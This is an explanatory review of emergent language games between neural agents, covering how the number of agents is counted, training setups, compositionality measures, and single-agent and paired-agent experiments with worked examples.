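# One, two or many agents in emergent language games: how the number of agents shapes the language

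## Language games and three ways of counting their agents

An emergent language game is a cooperative task for artificial agents that begin without a shared language. One agent knows something that another needs, they can communicate only through arbitrary symbols, and both earn a reward when the information gets across. Over many thousands of rounds the agents develop a code that maps things to messages, which researchers study much as a linguist would study an unfamiliar language. Some want to test ideas about the origin of human language, which left no record of its early stages. Others want machines that can work out among themselves how to communicate. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues reviewed 181 publications on the subject in *Emergent Language* (2024) and found that interest rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to neural networks that learn from reward.

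Emergent language games have anywhere from one agent to a thousand. A single network may decode its own messages, a speaker and a listener may train only with each other, or a population of three or more agents may keep changing partners. Larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages, so it was natural to expect the same of networks. To judge whether this is true, one first has to know what the game is and what an experimenter has counted when reporting a group of ten.

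### Lewis's signalling game

The games descend from the work of the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* appeared in 1969. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, but people would already need a language to agree on a convention. Bertrand Russell could not picture "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" settling what to call a cow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis responded to this problem with a theory of convention that needs no agreement, explicit or tacit. Most such theories hold that a different arrangement would have worked equally well, as driving on the left would for Americans.

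Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives the game in its simplest form. Nature picks one of N states. A speaker ("sender" in Skyrms and much of the field) sees the state and sends one of N signals, which have no meaning at the start. A listener ("receiver") sees only the signal and picks one of N acts. Exactly one act fits each state, and both players get 1 if the act fits and 0 if it does not.

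Lewis called the players' combined rules a signalling system if the act always fits the state. With three states there are 3! = 6 signalling systems, one for each way of assigning the signals to the states, and all six work equally well. The players can also settle into worse equilibria. In a pooling equilibrium, the speaker sends the same signal whatever the state, the listener always picks the act that suits the most common state, and neither gains by changing alone. In partial pooling, the speaker uses one signal for two of the three states, so the players succeed two times in three if the states are equally likely.

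Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Skyrms replaced reason with natural selection or simple learning, which do not guarantee success. Nearly every starting mixture of strategies evolves into a signalling system when there are two equally likely states, but with three, a non-negligible share gets stuck in partial pooling. In neural work, the players are networks, and gradient descent adjusts their parameters after each round or batch of rounds.

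### Picking an object and rebuilding one

Lewis's game has two common neural forms. *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) formally sets out one of them, the referential game. The speaker sees a target object and sends a message. The listener receives the message and a shuffled set of candidates, containing the target and distractors, and has to pick the target. Kim uses ten candidates, so random guessing succeeds one time in ten.

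In the reconstruction game the listener has no candidates and must rebuild the object from the message alone. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) describes each object by a few attributes, such as colour and shape, each with a fixed number of values. One of its settings has two attributes of 100 values each, which makes 10,000 objects, so a blind guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Peters and colleagues compare this game to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a small internal code and then restores it, with the message as the code. They add that early papers often used the two names interchangeably, which matters when comparing old results.

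The referential game leaves more for the designer to decide, including which candidates the listener sees. If every candidate has a different colour, a code for colours is enough, and shape may never enter the language. Chaabouni and colleagues chose reconstruction partly because earlier work had shown that codes in the referential game depend on the number and distribution of distractors. The designer must also decide whether the speaker sees the distractors, and whether both agents see the same picture of the target. Kim shows them different pictures from the same class, which encourages them to communicate the category rather than match pixels.

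### One round, step by step

Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, break a round into observation, message, action, reward and update. In the reconstruction game it runs like this:

1. The game draws an object v, say a blue circle, and shows it to the speaker as a string of zeros with a single 1 for each attribute.
2. The speaker's network assigns a probability to every symbol in a fixed vocabulary and draws one at random. It feeds that symbol back into itself and draws the next, until the message m is complete.
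3. The listener's network reads m and gives, for each attribute, a probability to every possible value.
4. The game compares these probabilities with the true object and computes a reward.
5. Each network changes its own parameters.

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, write out the last two steps. Let p_k be the probability that the listener gives to the correct value of attribute k, and let there be K attributes. The listener minimises the cross-entropy loss

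L = −(1/K) × (log p_1 + … + log p_K).

If the listener gives probability 0.8 to "blue" and 0.5 to "circle", the loss is about 0.46 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the listener gave both probability 1. The loss is a smooth function of the listener's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent works.

The speaker cannot learn in the same way. Its message consists of discrete symbols, and a small change in its parameters does not turn one symbol into a slightly different one. It therefore uses a policy gradient, usually the REINFORCE rule, which needs only a score. The speaker's reward is r = −L, here −0.46, and it minimises

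−r × log π(m | v),

where π(m | v) is the probability that it sends message m for object v. Rewards of this kind are never positive, so Chaabouni and colleagues subtract a running average of past rewards. Suppose that average stands at −0.7. The blue-circle message did 0.24 better than usual, and the update makes it more likely next time. They also add a bonus for spreading probability over several symbols, which keeps the speaker trying alternatives. One other method, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation so that the listener's gradient can flow back into the speaker. Chaabouni and colleagues preferred the combination of REINFORCE and cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it converged more reliably.

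The listener thus learns from more information than the speaker, because it finds out the right answer every time while the speaker gets only a score. The gap is widest in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), where both agents earn 1 for success and 0 for failure. After a failed round, the speaker's loss is multiplied by zero, so it learns nothing, but the listener still sees the target and updates as usual.

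### How many codes solve the game

Reward does little to determine the code. Suppose each object has two attributes with three possible values each, giving nine objects, and each message has two symbols from an alphabet of three, giving nine messages. A code is perfect when no two objects share a message. The first object can take any of the nine messages, the next any of the remaining eight, and so on, so there are 9! = 362,880 perfect codes. Each earns full reward with a listener that has learned it.

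In some perfect codes, one position of the message always names the shape and the other always names the colour. These codes are compositional by position, meaning that parts of the message stand for parts of the object. There are 2 ways to assign the positions, 3! ways to match symbols to shapes and 3! ways to match symbols to colours, which gives 2 × 3! × 3! = 72 such codes, or one in every 5,040 perfect codes.

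Longer messages make it less likely that a code picked at random is orderly. Three-symbol messages give 27 options for the same nine objects, and about 1.7 trillion ways to give each object its own message. Agents seem to need the spare messages. In settings with 625 or more objects, Chaabouni and colleagues found that the smallest set of possible messages with which agents learned the game was, on average, 5.9 times as large as the set of objects. Training does not pick evenly among codes, since networks learn some mappings more easily than others. But any pull towards an orderly code has to come from something other than the reward for being understood.

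### Measuring the code

The usual measure of order is topographic similarity. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) traces it to work by Brighton and Kirby in 2006 and dates its return to the field to 2018. It is the correlation, over all pairs of objects, between how far apart two objects are and how far apart their messages are. Object distance is the number of attributes on which the two differ. Message distance is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other. The correlation is Spearman's rank correlation, so only the ordering of the distances matters.

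An example small enough to do by hand comes from lecture slides by Kirby, in *The evolution of compositionality*, with two shapes, two colours and two-syllable words built from "ba" and "ki". Here are two perfect codes for it:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red square | baba | baba |
| red circle | kiba | kiba |
| blue square | baki | kiki |
| blue circle | kiki | baki |

The four objects make six pairs. The object distances are 1, 1 and 2 from the red square to the red circle, blue square and blue circle, then 2 and 1 from the red circle to the blue square and blue circle, and 1 between the two blue objects. Counting a syllable as one symbol, the message distances in code A are the same list, so its topographic similarity is 1. In code B they are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1. Both lists average 4/3, the products of their deviations sum to −2/3, and the squared deviations of each list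 sum to 4/3, so the correlation is −0.5. Of the 24 perfect codes for these objects, 8 have a topographic similarity of 1 and the other 16 have −0.5.

Code B is less chaotic than its score suggests. Its second syllable always identifies the colour. Its first syllable identifies the shape only once the colour is known, because "ba" covers the red square and the blue circle, and "ki" the other two. Chaabouni and colleagues proposed positional disentanglement, a measure that captures this. For each position in the message, it takes the symbol's information about the attribute it best predicts, subtracts its information about the runner-up, divides by the entropy of the position (how much its symbol varies), and averages the results over positions. Code A scores 1 and code B 0.5. A companion measure, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, ignores order and uses only how often each symbol occurs. Code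 A scores 0 on it, because a message with a single "ba" could describe a red circle or a blue square.

So each measure of compositionality captures only one kind. Topographic similarity is the least specific, and Chaabouni and colleagues note that two codes built on quite different principles can have the same score. The score also depends on the game. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) reports significantly higher values in the referential game than in reconstruction. The measure may fail altogether with photographs, which have no obvious list of attributes to compare. *Emergent Communication* (2022) tried two distances between images and found no trend in topographic similarity with either, even when the agents were getting better at handling new images.

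That last ability is generalisation, success on objects that never appeared in training. In attribute games, researchers hold back some combinations of attributes, so agents might train on blue triangles and red circles and meet blue circles only in the test. Chaabouni and colleagues held back 10 per cent of objects and compared generalisation with their three measures of compositionality across 141 settings. Generalisation correlated significantly with any of the measures in only 4 settings. In one setting that they examined closely, codes with more than 98 per cent success on new objects had positional disentanglement from 0.02 to 0.72. Generalisation therefore cannot be used to measure compositionality, although some papers have used it that way.

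Everything so far describes one speaker's code. With several speakers, we can also measure whether they share a code. *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) uses language similarity, which is 1 minus the edit distance between two speakers' messages for the same object, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over objects. Rita and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, call nearly the same quantity speaker synchronisation. Toquebiau and colleagues, whose agents send single symbols, measure conventionality, the probability that two agents drawn at random use the same symbol for the same scene. If seven of ten agents use one symbol for a scene and the other three use another, conventionality is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or about 53 per cent. The two measures are the same for single symbols, but for longer messages language similarity also counts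 partial overlap.

Success can be high even when similarity is low. Michel and colleagues give their agents a vocabulary of 20 symbols and let each message contain up to ten, which allows roughly ten trillion messages for the 10,000 objects in one of their two datasets. Twenty speakers could each keep a private code without any two of them using the same message for different objects, and a listener with enough capacity could learn all twenty codes.

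The new-partner test reveals such differences by measuring success between agents that never trained together. Michel and colleagues apply it within a population, to speakers and listeners that training never paired. Kim applies it across populations that have had no contact, and measures each direction separately, since one group's listeners may understand the other group's speakers better than the reverse. The nine-object game shows why this is a hard test. If two separate pairs each arrive at a perfect code, with all 362,880 codes equally likely, the speaker from one pair and the listener from the other get one object in nine right on average, which is chance. The average is the same if both pairs are restricted to the 72 compositional codes. A compositional code may be easier for a new partner to learn, but it is no easier to understand on first hearing.

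### Single agents, pairs and populations

Peters and colleagues sort the literature into single-agent, dual-agent and population settings. They found that the single-agent setting is rare and mostly used to train interfaces between people and machines or to fine-tune existing models. An agent talking to itself is a separate case, and their search, from June 2024, found no current work on such internal communication. Dual-agent settings are common, typically with one agent that only speaks and one that only listens. Population settings are also well represented. They need more computing power but offer more ways to regularise a code (to keep it from fitting one partner too closely) and to observe how it evolves.

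Peters and colleagues also classify games by cooperation and symmetry, whatever the number of agents. In most studies the agents share their rewards fully, and only one study in the review was fully competitive. On symmetry, they argue that fixed roles produce languages of directives, in which the listener obeys and never answers. Random assignment of roles, or a task like negotiation between equals, allows something closer to conversation. This criticism seems fairer for games where a listener moves about a world on instruction than for a naming game, where the listener has little to obey. In both, though, a fixed listener never has to produce the code it understands.

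The third axis, which matters only in groups, is whether messages go to a chosen recipient or to everybody. Broadcasting spreads information faster. Targeted messages encourage group dynamics and regularisation, according to Peters and colleagues, and agents can learn whom to address.

### What a group of ten contains

A pair is a speaker and a listener that train only with each other, so it clearly has two agents. In larger groups, a number can refer to networks, agents in one role, or participants that fill both roles. Skyrms makes a related distinction for evolving creatures. Signalling between species needs a model with one population of senders and another of receivers, whereas alarm calls within a species can be modelled with a single population, since each animal sometimes calls and sometimes hears.

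Rita and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, write N for the number of speakers and add N listeners, so their smallest population, N = 2, already has four networks. Any of the N speakers may meet any of the N listeners, which makes N × N possible pairs. Michel and colleagues start from the same arrangement and then redefine an agent as one speaker tied to one listener, which halves the number of agents and leaves the networks as they were. Kim's agents both speak and listen but keep separate parameters for the two jobs. Those of Toquebiau and colleagues use one set of parameters for both, and their comparison group with fixed roles splits the same total into halves. "Ten" therefore comes out as follows:

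| Study | What the ten are | Separately trained parts | Possible speaker–listener pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rita and colleagues (2022) | speakers, with ten listeners besides | 20 | 100 |
| Michel and colleagues | speaker–listener couples | 20 | up to 100 |
| Kim | two-way agents with separate modules | 20 | 100, or 90 if no agent addresses itself |
| Toquebiau and colleagues, two-way | two-way agents with shared parameters | 10 | 90 |
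| Toquebiau and colleagues, fixed roles | five speakers and five listeners | 10 | 25 |

A result "for ten agents" can come from 25 pairings or from 100. An experimenter may allow even fewer, because a communication graph, the record of which agents may meet, can exclude most pairs.

### Equal training for unequal groups

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents, so it is hard to give a small group and a large one the same amount of training. Kim compares three policies.

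An experimenter can fix the number of updates per agent. If every network gets 100,000 and any speaker can play with any listener, a lone speaker and listener spend all 100,000 rounds together. With ten of each, any given pair plays about 10,000 rounds, and with a hundred of each, about 1,000. Kim objects that large groups are then undertrained, since each network has more partners to satisfy and less time with each. Toquebiau and colleagues use this method, with 100,000 interactions per agent in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000. Any two agents meet about 11,000 times in the smallest group and about 100 times in the largest. Success on the test scenes falls from 99 to 96 per cent, which they attribute to the greater number of partners and the time that knowledge takes to spread.

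Fixing the number of rounds per pair reverses the problem. If each pair plays 100,000 rounds, a network in the group with 100 networks on each side goes through 10 million updates, 100 times as many as a network in the lone pair. Kim expects such networks to overfit to their training partners, and any difference between the groups might then come from the extra training.

Kim trains every group until its members reach a set accuracy with each other on held-out data, so groups of different sizes are equally competent when their codes are compared. In Kim's experiments, the total training needed grew only about in proportion to group size, although the number of pairs grew with its square. With this method, though, the amount of training varies with whatever is under study. When Toquebiau and colleagues trained ten agents to 95 per cent success on photographs of faces, the two-way agents needed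 about 500,000 interactions and the fixed-role group about 20 million, so the codes they compared came from agents with a fortyfold difference in experience.

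## One agent: talking to itself or to a partner outside training

Researchers call a game single-agent when an agent decodes its own messages (self-communication), when an agent learns with a partner that isn't being trained (a person or a finished program), or when the game adjusts an existing language model. If the partner is a finished program or the learner is an existing language model, the agent has to fit a language that is already there rather than invent one.

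### A speaker that is its own listener

An agent that plays the reconstruction game alone is an autoencoder, with its speaking half as the encoder and its listening half as the decoder. Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping representation through communication*, describe even the ordinary autoencoder this way, as an encoder that must learn to communicate with one fixed decoder, before they turn to communities of autoencoders that swap partners. For an input x, an encoder e and a decoder d, training minimises

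L = ‖x − d(e(x))‖,

the distance between the input and its reconstruction. Here e(x) is a list of real numbers. If it is a string of symbols instead, the result is a discrete autoencoder, the term in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019) for a speaker and listener taken together. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (2019) goes the other way and interprets a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs probabilities, as a communication channel.

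The encoder-decoder comparison also fits two agents. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022), which studies two-agent communication, uses "speaker-listener" and "encoder-decoder" interchangeably. When gradients flow from listener to speaker, as they do with Gumbel-Softmax, the pair is mathematically one network with a bottleneck. In self-communication, however, the two halves can share parts, and the agent never has to understand another agent.

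Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *VQEL*, used the shared parts to get gradients through the message. Their work appeared nine months after the search in which Peters and colleagues had found no current studies of internal communication. The agent plays a referential game with itself:

1. It turns the target object into a vector v_o.
2. A recurrent network produces a vector z for each position in the message.
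3. The agent replaces each z with the nearest entry e in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. The entry's place in the list is the symbol.
4. The listening half reads the chosen codebook vectors and condenses them into one vector v_m.
5. The loss compares v_m with the target and the distractors.

With s as a measure of similarity, the loss is

L = −log [ exp s(v_m, v_o) / Σ exp s(v_m, v_o′) ] + β‖z − e‖²,

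where the sum runs over the target and all distractors. If the message has similarity 2 to the target and 0 to a single distractor, the first term is about 0.13. The second, the commitment term, keeps z close to the entry that the agent picked.

Step 3 has no useful gradient, because a slight change in z usually leaves the same entry nearest. The straight-through estimator therefore treats z and e as the same vector, but only in the backward pass. Suppose the codebook holds (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network outputs z = (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05 and 1.45, so the listening half reads (1, 0). If the gradient step for that vector is (−0.03, +0.05), training moves z by the same amount, to (0.87, 0.25), and the symbol does not change. After nine such steps z is at (0.63, 0.65), the other entry is nearer, and the agent uses a different symbol. This example leaves out the commitment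 term, which would slow the move. The agent learns in which direction each part of its message should change, while a speaker that learns by REINFORCE gets only a score for its whole message.

### Why one agent needs no convention

Lewis's players had to arrive at matching rules separately. In self-communication, one loss sets both rules, so the agent can use any of the 362,880 perfect codes for the nine-object game without having to agree with anyone. The numbering of the symbols does not matter either. If we shuffle the codebook of Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah so that the entry for symbol 3 becomes the entry for symbol 7, the listening half still reads the same vectors and the loss does not change. The numbering matters only when another agent, which cannot see the codebook, receives the symbols.

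The two halves have to be trained together, however. Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024) showed this in *NeLLCom-X* with agents that first learn a small artificial language from examples. The language has 720 meanings, each describing who does what to whom, and speakers can distinguish subject from object by word order or by a marker on the object. The researchers paired agents that had learned opposite word-order preferences, one putting the subject first 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, both with few markers. In one condition, each agent also spent one turn talking to itself after every ten turns with its partner. In the other, it talked only to its partner.

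Without turns in which each agent talked to itself, partners understood each other but scored extremely low at understanding their own messages. In many pairs, the two agents used opposite word orders. One would say "Tom Jerry chase" when Tom chases Jerry, and the other would use the same words when Jerry chases Tom. Each had learned to interpret its partner's order while speaking its own. Each agent's speaking and listening halves already shared representations of words and meanings, but this was not enough to make the two halves use the same order.

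Lian and colleagues also let agents talk only to themselves, in sets of 50 that had learned a language with free word order and optional markers. The agents understood themselves better over 60 turns. Some came close to an economical solution, either a fixed order without markers or a free order with a marker every time. Many others ended up with more order or marking than they needed. An agent can still understand its own redundant messages, so self-communication puts little pressure on it to remove the redundancy.

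### The obverter technique

An agent can also use its own understanding of messages to talk to others. In the obverter technique, the speaker picks the message that it would understand best if it were the listener. It has no access to the listener's internal state, so it assumes that the listener works the same way it does. *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning From Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018) traces the approach to simulations of language evolution, including one from 1998 in which John Batali had twenty small networks teach each other names for 100 meanings.

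In Batali's simulation the learner was shown the speaker's intended meaning, and Choi and colleagues removed this help. Their two agents take turns as speaker and listener. Each sees a picture of one of 40 objects (eight colours times five shapes), and the listener has to decide whether the two pictures show the same object. A single recurrent network handles both speaking and listening. Given a picture and a message, it outputs a number ŷ between 0 and 1, its confidence that the message fits the picture. The speaker composes a message as follows:

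1. It looks at its own picture and starts with an empty message.
2. It tries every symbol as the next one and computes ŷ for each.
3. It keeps the symbol with the highest ŷ.
4. It repeats this until ŷ passes a threshold or the message reaches its maximum length.

With five symbols and at most 20 positions, choosing a message takes no more than 100 such checks, although there are about 95 trillion strings of full length. The search is greedy, so it can miss a better message that starts badly. The speaker's parameters stay fixed during the round. Only the listener learns, by ordinary gradient descent on whether its answer was right, so no gradient has to pass through the discrete message.

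The agents first learned to name only the colour, which makes the listener right for 36 of the 40 objects it might be looking at, and accuracy stuck at 90 to 92 per cent. When Choi and colleagues chose the pictures so that a fifth of the pairs matched in colour but not in shape, accuracy reached 98 per cent. Most messages then had a first part for the shape and a second part for the colour, with some irregularities. When the researchers showed the speaker five objects held out of training, the listener was right 91 to 97 per cent of the time.

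The technique does not produce a common language straight away. At one point in training, accuracy was above 93 per cent even though the two agents' names for the same object had nothing in common. Each understood messages that it would never have sent itself. Later the names largely converged. The assumption about the partner also limits the technique, because, as *Developmentally motivated emergence of compositional communication via template transfer* (2019) points out, the agents need identical architectures and a task in which they can swap roles. Choi and colleagues suggest that their results can also be read as those of a single agent, a network that learns to separate the colour and shape in a scene without labels for either.

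### A partner that does not learn

If the listener is a finished program, only the speaker can adapt. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) is the only work Peters and colleagues cite on single agents trained as interfaces between people and machines. The agent sits between a user and an existing question-answering system called BiDAF. It rewrites the user's question in many ways, sends the versions to BiDAF and picks the best answer. The researchers treated BiDAF as a black box and could not send gradients through it, so they trained the rewriter by policy gradient. The reward was the F1 score, which measures the overlap between BiDAF's answer and the correct one. Since the rewriter chooses from about 16,000 word pieces at each step, they first trained it to paraphrase ordinary questions.

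The questions came from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with function words removed. The full agent's F1 score was 11.4 points higher than that of BiDAF given the original questions, which closed 66 per cent of the gap to human performance. The best single rewrite gained only about 2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from asking many versions and choosing among the answers.

Training also changed the agent's English. One clue read "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". The paraphraser turned it into "Who influenced count wrote war?", but after training with BiDAF, the agent rewrote it as "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" Of the trained agent's top rewrites, 99.8 per cent began with "What is name". They repeated informative words and were on average almost twice as long as the paraphraser's. Sometimes the agent made up words, such as "densey" for "dense",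 which BiDAF could still use because it reads words character by character. Buck and colleagues recognised old techniques from information retrieval in the rewrites, such as giving more weight to rare terms. They suspected that BiDAF was mostly matching patterns, which would mean the odd English tells us more about BiDAF than about the agent.

A human partner adapts even though no optimiser updates them. *First Contact* (2022) reverses the roles, making the person the speaker and the machine the listener. The user sends commands, and the interface has to learn what they mean without correct answers or a reward for doing the right thing. The method, MIMI, starts with a random interface, lets the user get used to it, and measures the mutual information between each command and the change that follows in the environment. Reinforcement learning then updates the interface to increase this mutual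 information.

Suppose a user moves a cursor with two equally common commands. If each command always moves the cursor in its own direction, the mutual information between command and movement is one bit. If the cursor ignores the commands, it is zero. An interface with left and right swapped also scores one bit. Either convention works equally well by this measure, as in Lewis's game, and the user has to learn whichever one the interface has. Every measurement takes the user's time, so a person cannot supply the hundreds of thousands of rounds that neural agents often play.

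### Fine-tuning a language model through a game

For fine-tuning, Peters and colleagues cite a 2022 workshop paper by Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and others, which proposed communication games as a general way to improve existing models. The same group tested two versions in *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (Downey, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). They started from mBART, a model already trained on text in 25 languages, and tried to improve translation for languages with few translated texts.

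In the game, mBART's decoder acts as speaker and its encoder as listener. The speaker describes an image in English or in the other language of the pair, chosen at random, and the listener has to pick the image from among distractors. If both languages have to identify the same images, the model should come to represent them in similar ways. Gradients pass through the words by straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. The loss is

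L = L_image + λ × L_KL,

where L_image is small when the listener picks the right image. L_KL measures, word by word, how far the speaker's choices stray from those of a language model that takes no part in the game. If the speaker gives probability 0.5 to a word to which that model gives 0.001, the word adds 0.5 × log(0.5/0.001), or about 3.1, to the penalty at that position. The reward that Buck and colleagues used had no such term, which may be why their agent drifted so far from English.

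Downey and colleagues compared two versions of the game with ordinary unsupervised training. In one, the speaker saw the image. In the other, it read an English caption of it. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the two directions:

| Language paired with English | No game | Speaker sees image | Speaker reads caption |
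|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 14.90 | 15.30 | 15.58 |
| German | 22.39 | 21.93 | 22.42 |
| Nepali | 3.60 | 3.43 | 4.14 |
| Sinhala | 2.95 | 0.04 | 3.02 |

The caption version did better in all four languages, but the gain was proportionally large only for Nepali, at 15 per cent. Each figure is the best of three runs, and results varied a lot between runs, so the differences for German and Sinhala may be noise. Downey and colleagues suspect that the image version failed because the speaker learned to describe image vectors unlike anything the encoder produces, whereas in translation the decoder must work from the encoder's output. The game can thus teach the two halves to cooperate in a way that is of little use for the experimenter's task.

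### Choosing the bottleneck and finding an outsider

An agent on its own gets no pressure towards an orderly language from other agents, so the designer has to supply it by limiting the channel, adding a penalty or choosing which objects the agent must tell apart. Choi and colleagues found that a larger vocabulary and longer messages made their game easier to win but the messages harder to analyse for compositional patterns. They settled on a vocabulary of five symbols and 20 positions per message. The stopping rule also kept messages short, and the choice of pictures led the agent to encode shape in its messages. The order in the language therefore came from these design decisions as well as from learning.

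Limiting the number of possible messages does not by itself guarantee a systematic language. Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah gave their agent ten symbols and four positions, which makes 10,000 messages for the 10,000 objects in one of their datasets. The agent's messages left much less uncertainty about the object than those of a speaker and listener trained together with Gumbel-Softmax (0.12 against 1.04 on their entropy measure). But they were no more systematic, with a topographic similarity of 0.19 against 0.21 for the pair.

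Nor does success at self-communication show whether anyone else could use the code. To find out, Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah froze the speaker after 50 passes through the data and trained a new listener on its messages for another 50. They compared this with pairs that had trained together from the start for 100. The listener had to find the target among 100 candidates, so guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. These are the percentages of success:

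| Dataset | Agent with itself | New listener, frozen speaker | Pair, REINFORCE | Pair, Gumbel-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | 82 | 85 | 51 | 78 |
| Coloured shapes | 87 | 89 | 86 | 82 |
| Black-and-white shapes | 91 | 92 | 88 | 81 |
| Faces | 89 | 90 | 93 | 90 |

New listeners learned the private code well and did slightly better with it than the agent that invented it. The advantage over pairs is largest for attribute lists, where a speaker that learns only from scores often fails to find a workable code. Without training alone first, the same architecture reached only 28 per cent on these lists. A speaker that used Gumbel-Softmax gained nothing from training alone, so the codebook matters too. There was also no benefit when only the future listener practised alone, as one would expect if the practice builds the speaker's codebook.

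These listeners had 50 passes through the data to learn the code. Understanding a code on first encounter is much harder. Kim's sketching agents, trained only with themselves, scored 0.229 and 0.157 with new partners, where chance is 0.1.

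## Two agents: a speaker and a listener trained together

Most emergent language experiments use one speaker and one listener that train only with each other. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) lists well-known neural experiments, most of which were limited to a pair. The referential game between a pair is still a standard benchmark, according to *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026). Unlike an agent talking to itself, two agents must learn matching rules separately, and they usually succeed. But their codes often differ from human language, and researchers have studied why for years.

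### Narrowing the channel

By 2017, several groups had reported that agents invented languages people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, doubted that this happens on its own. In their game, A-Bot sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. Q-Bot cannot see the object but knows which of six tasks it has been given, each of which is to name two of the attributes in a particular order. In each of two rounds, Q-Bot sends a one-symbol question and A-Bot sends a one-symbol answer, so both agents speak and listen, but in fixed roles. Q-Bot then guesses both values.

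The agents trained on 80 per cent of the objects with REINFORCE and learned those almost perfectly in every setting. Their success on the remaining objects depended on how much room they had:

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | A-Bot remembers the first round | Both values right (%) | At least one right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4 | 94.9 |

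With 64 answer symbols, A-Bot could give 4,096 different pairs of answers. It mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols, so it had none for objects it had never seen.

The agents had three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per attribute and one per value. Unexpectedly, Q-Bot used its first question to identify the whole task, with one symbol for each pair of attributes. A-Bot then only had to identify one of 16 combinations of values, and it spread this information over both answers, so the second answer meant nothing without the first.

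Over two rounds, four answer symbols give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of answers, just enough for those 16 combinations. Without memory, A-Bot gives the same answer whenever it gets the same question about the same object, so Q-Bot learns nothing new by repeating a question. In this setting, one question symbol came to mean colour, another style and another shape, and each answer symbol had a fixed meaning for each question.

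The compositional code thus appeared once the agents could use almost no other kind. The test was also small, with about 13 objects, or 78 combinations of object and task. Chaabouni and colleagues later argued that we can learn little about networks from their failures to generalise in such tiny worlds. In their own games, success on new objects rose steeply with the number of possible objects (a rank correlation of 0.86), without any special restriction on the agents.

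### What the symbols refer to

When the objects are photographs, researchers may assume that a symbol stands for what a picture shows. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested this assumption by rebuilding a 2017 game by Angeliki Lazaridou and others. The speaker sees two photographs of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sends one of 100 symbols to tell the listener which one is the target. The listener sees both in random order and picks one, so guessing succeeds half the time.

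The researchers compared how the two agents represented the photographs internally. For each agent, they computed the similarity between every pair of photographs, and then correlated the two agents' similarities. After successful training the correlation was 0.98. Each agent's correlation with the original image features, which came from a network trained to recognise objects, was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in those features and −0.27 for the speaker. Photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the features and 0.94 for the speaker.

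When Bouchacourt and Baroni then showed the agents pure random noise, a pair that had trained on photographs succeeded 95 per cent of the time. In another version of the game, meant to elicit concepts, the agents saw different photographs of the same kind of thing. Pairs trained this way scored 83 per cent on new photographs and 87 per cent on noise.

A simple rule could produce this result, such as sending one symbol if the target is the brighter picture and another if it is the darker. This rule works for both photographs and noise, and neither symbol means anything outside the comparison. The agents' actual rule was harder to describe, but it also depended on comparing the two pictures. When the researchers swapped target and distractor, the speaker's most probable symbol changed for more than 99 per cent of the noise pairs. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) reports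 that agents trained on another set of photographs could also communicate about noise, about as well as they distinguished pictures with closely related content.

### Long messages for common things

Human languages tend to give short words to common meanings, a pattern called Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* tests whether a speaker and listener trained together do the same. The speaker had to name 1,000 objects that came up as unevenly as words do in text. The most common object came up 13 per cent of the time, and the rarest a thousandth as often. Messages could contain up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40, including the symbol that ends the message.

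The messages averaged 29.4 symbols, weighted by how often each object came up. By the same measure, English words average 3.7, and the most economical code possible would average 2.3. Even picking symbols at random until the end-of-message symbol came up would produce shorter messages, averaging 21.3. In most settings, the most common objects also got the longest messages, a pattern that an earlier survey of human and animal communication had not found in any system.

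To find the cause, the researchers looked at untrained networks. The speakers had no preference for length, and their messages were as long as the monkey's. The listeners' internal states, however, were further apart for the pair's long messages than for English words. Long messages are therefore easier for a listener to tell apart, and training does not penalize the speaker for sending them.

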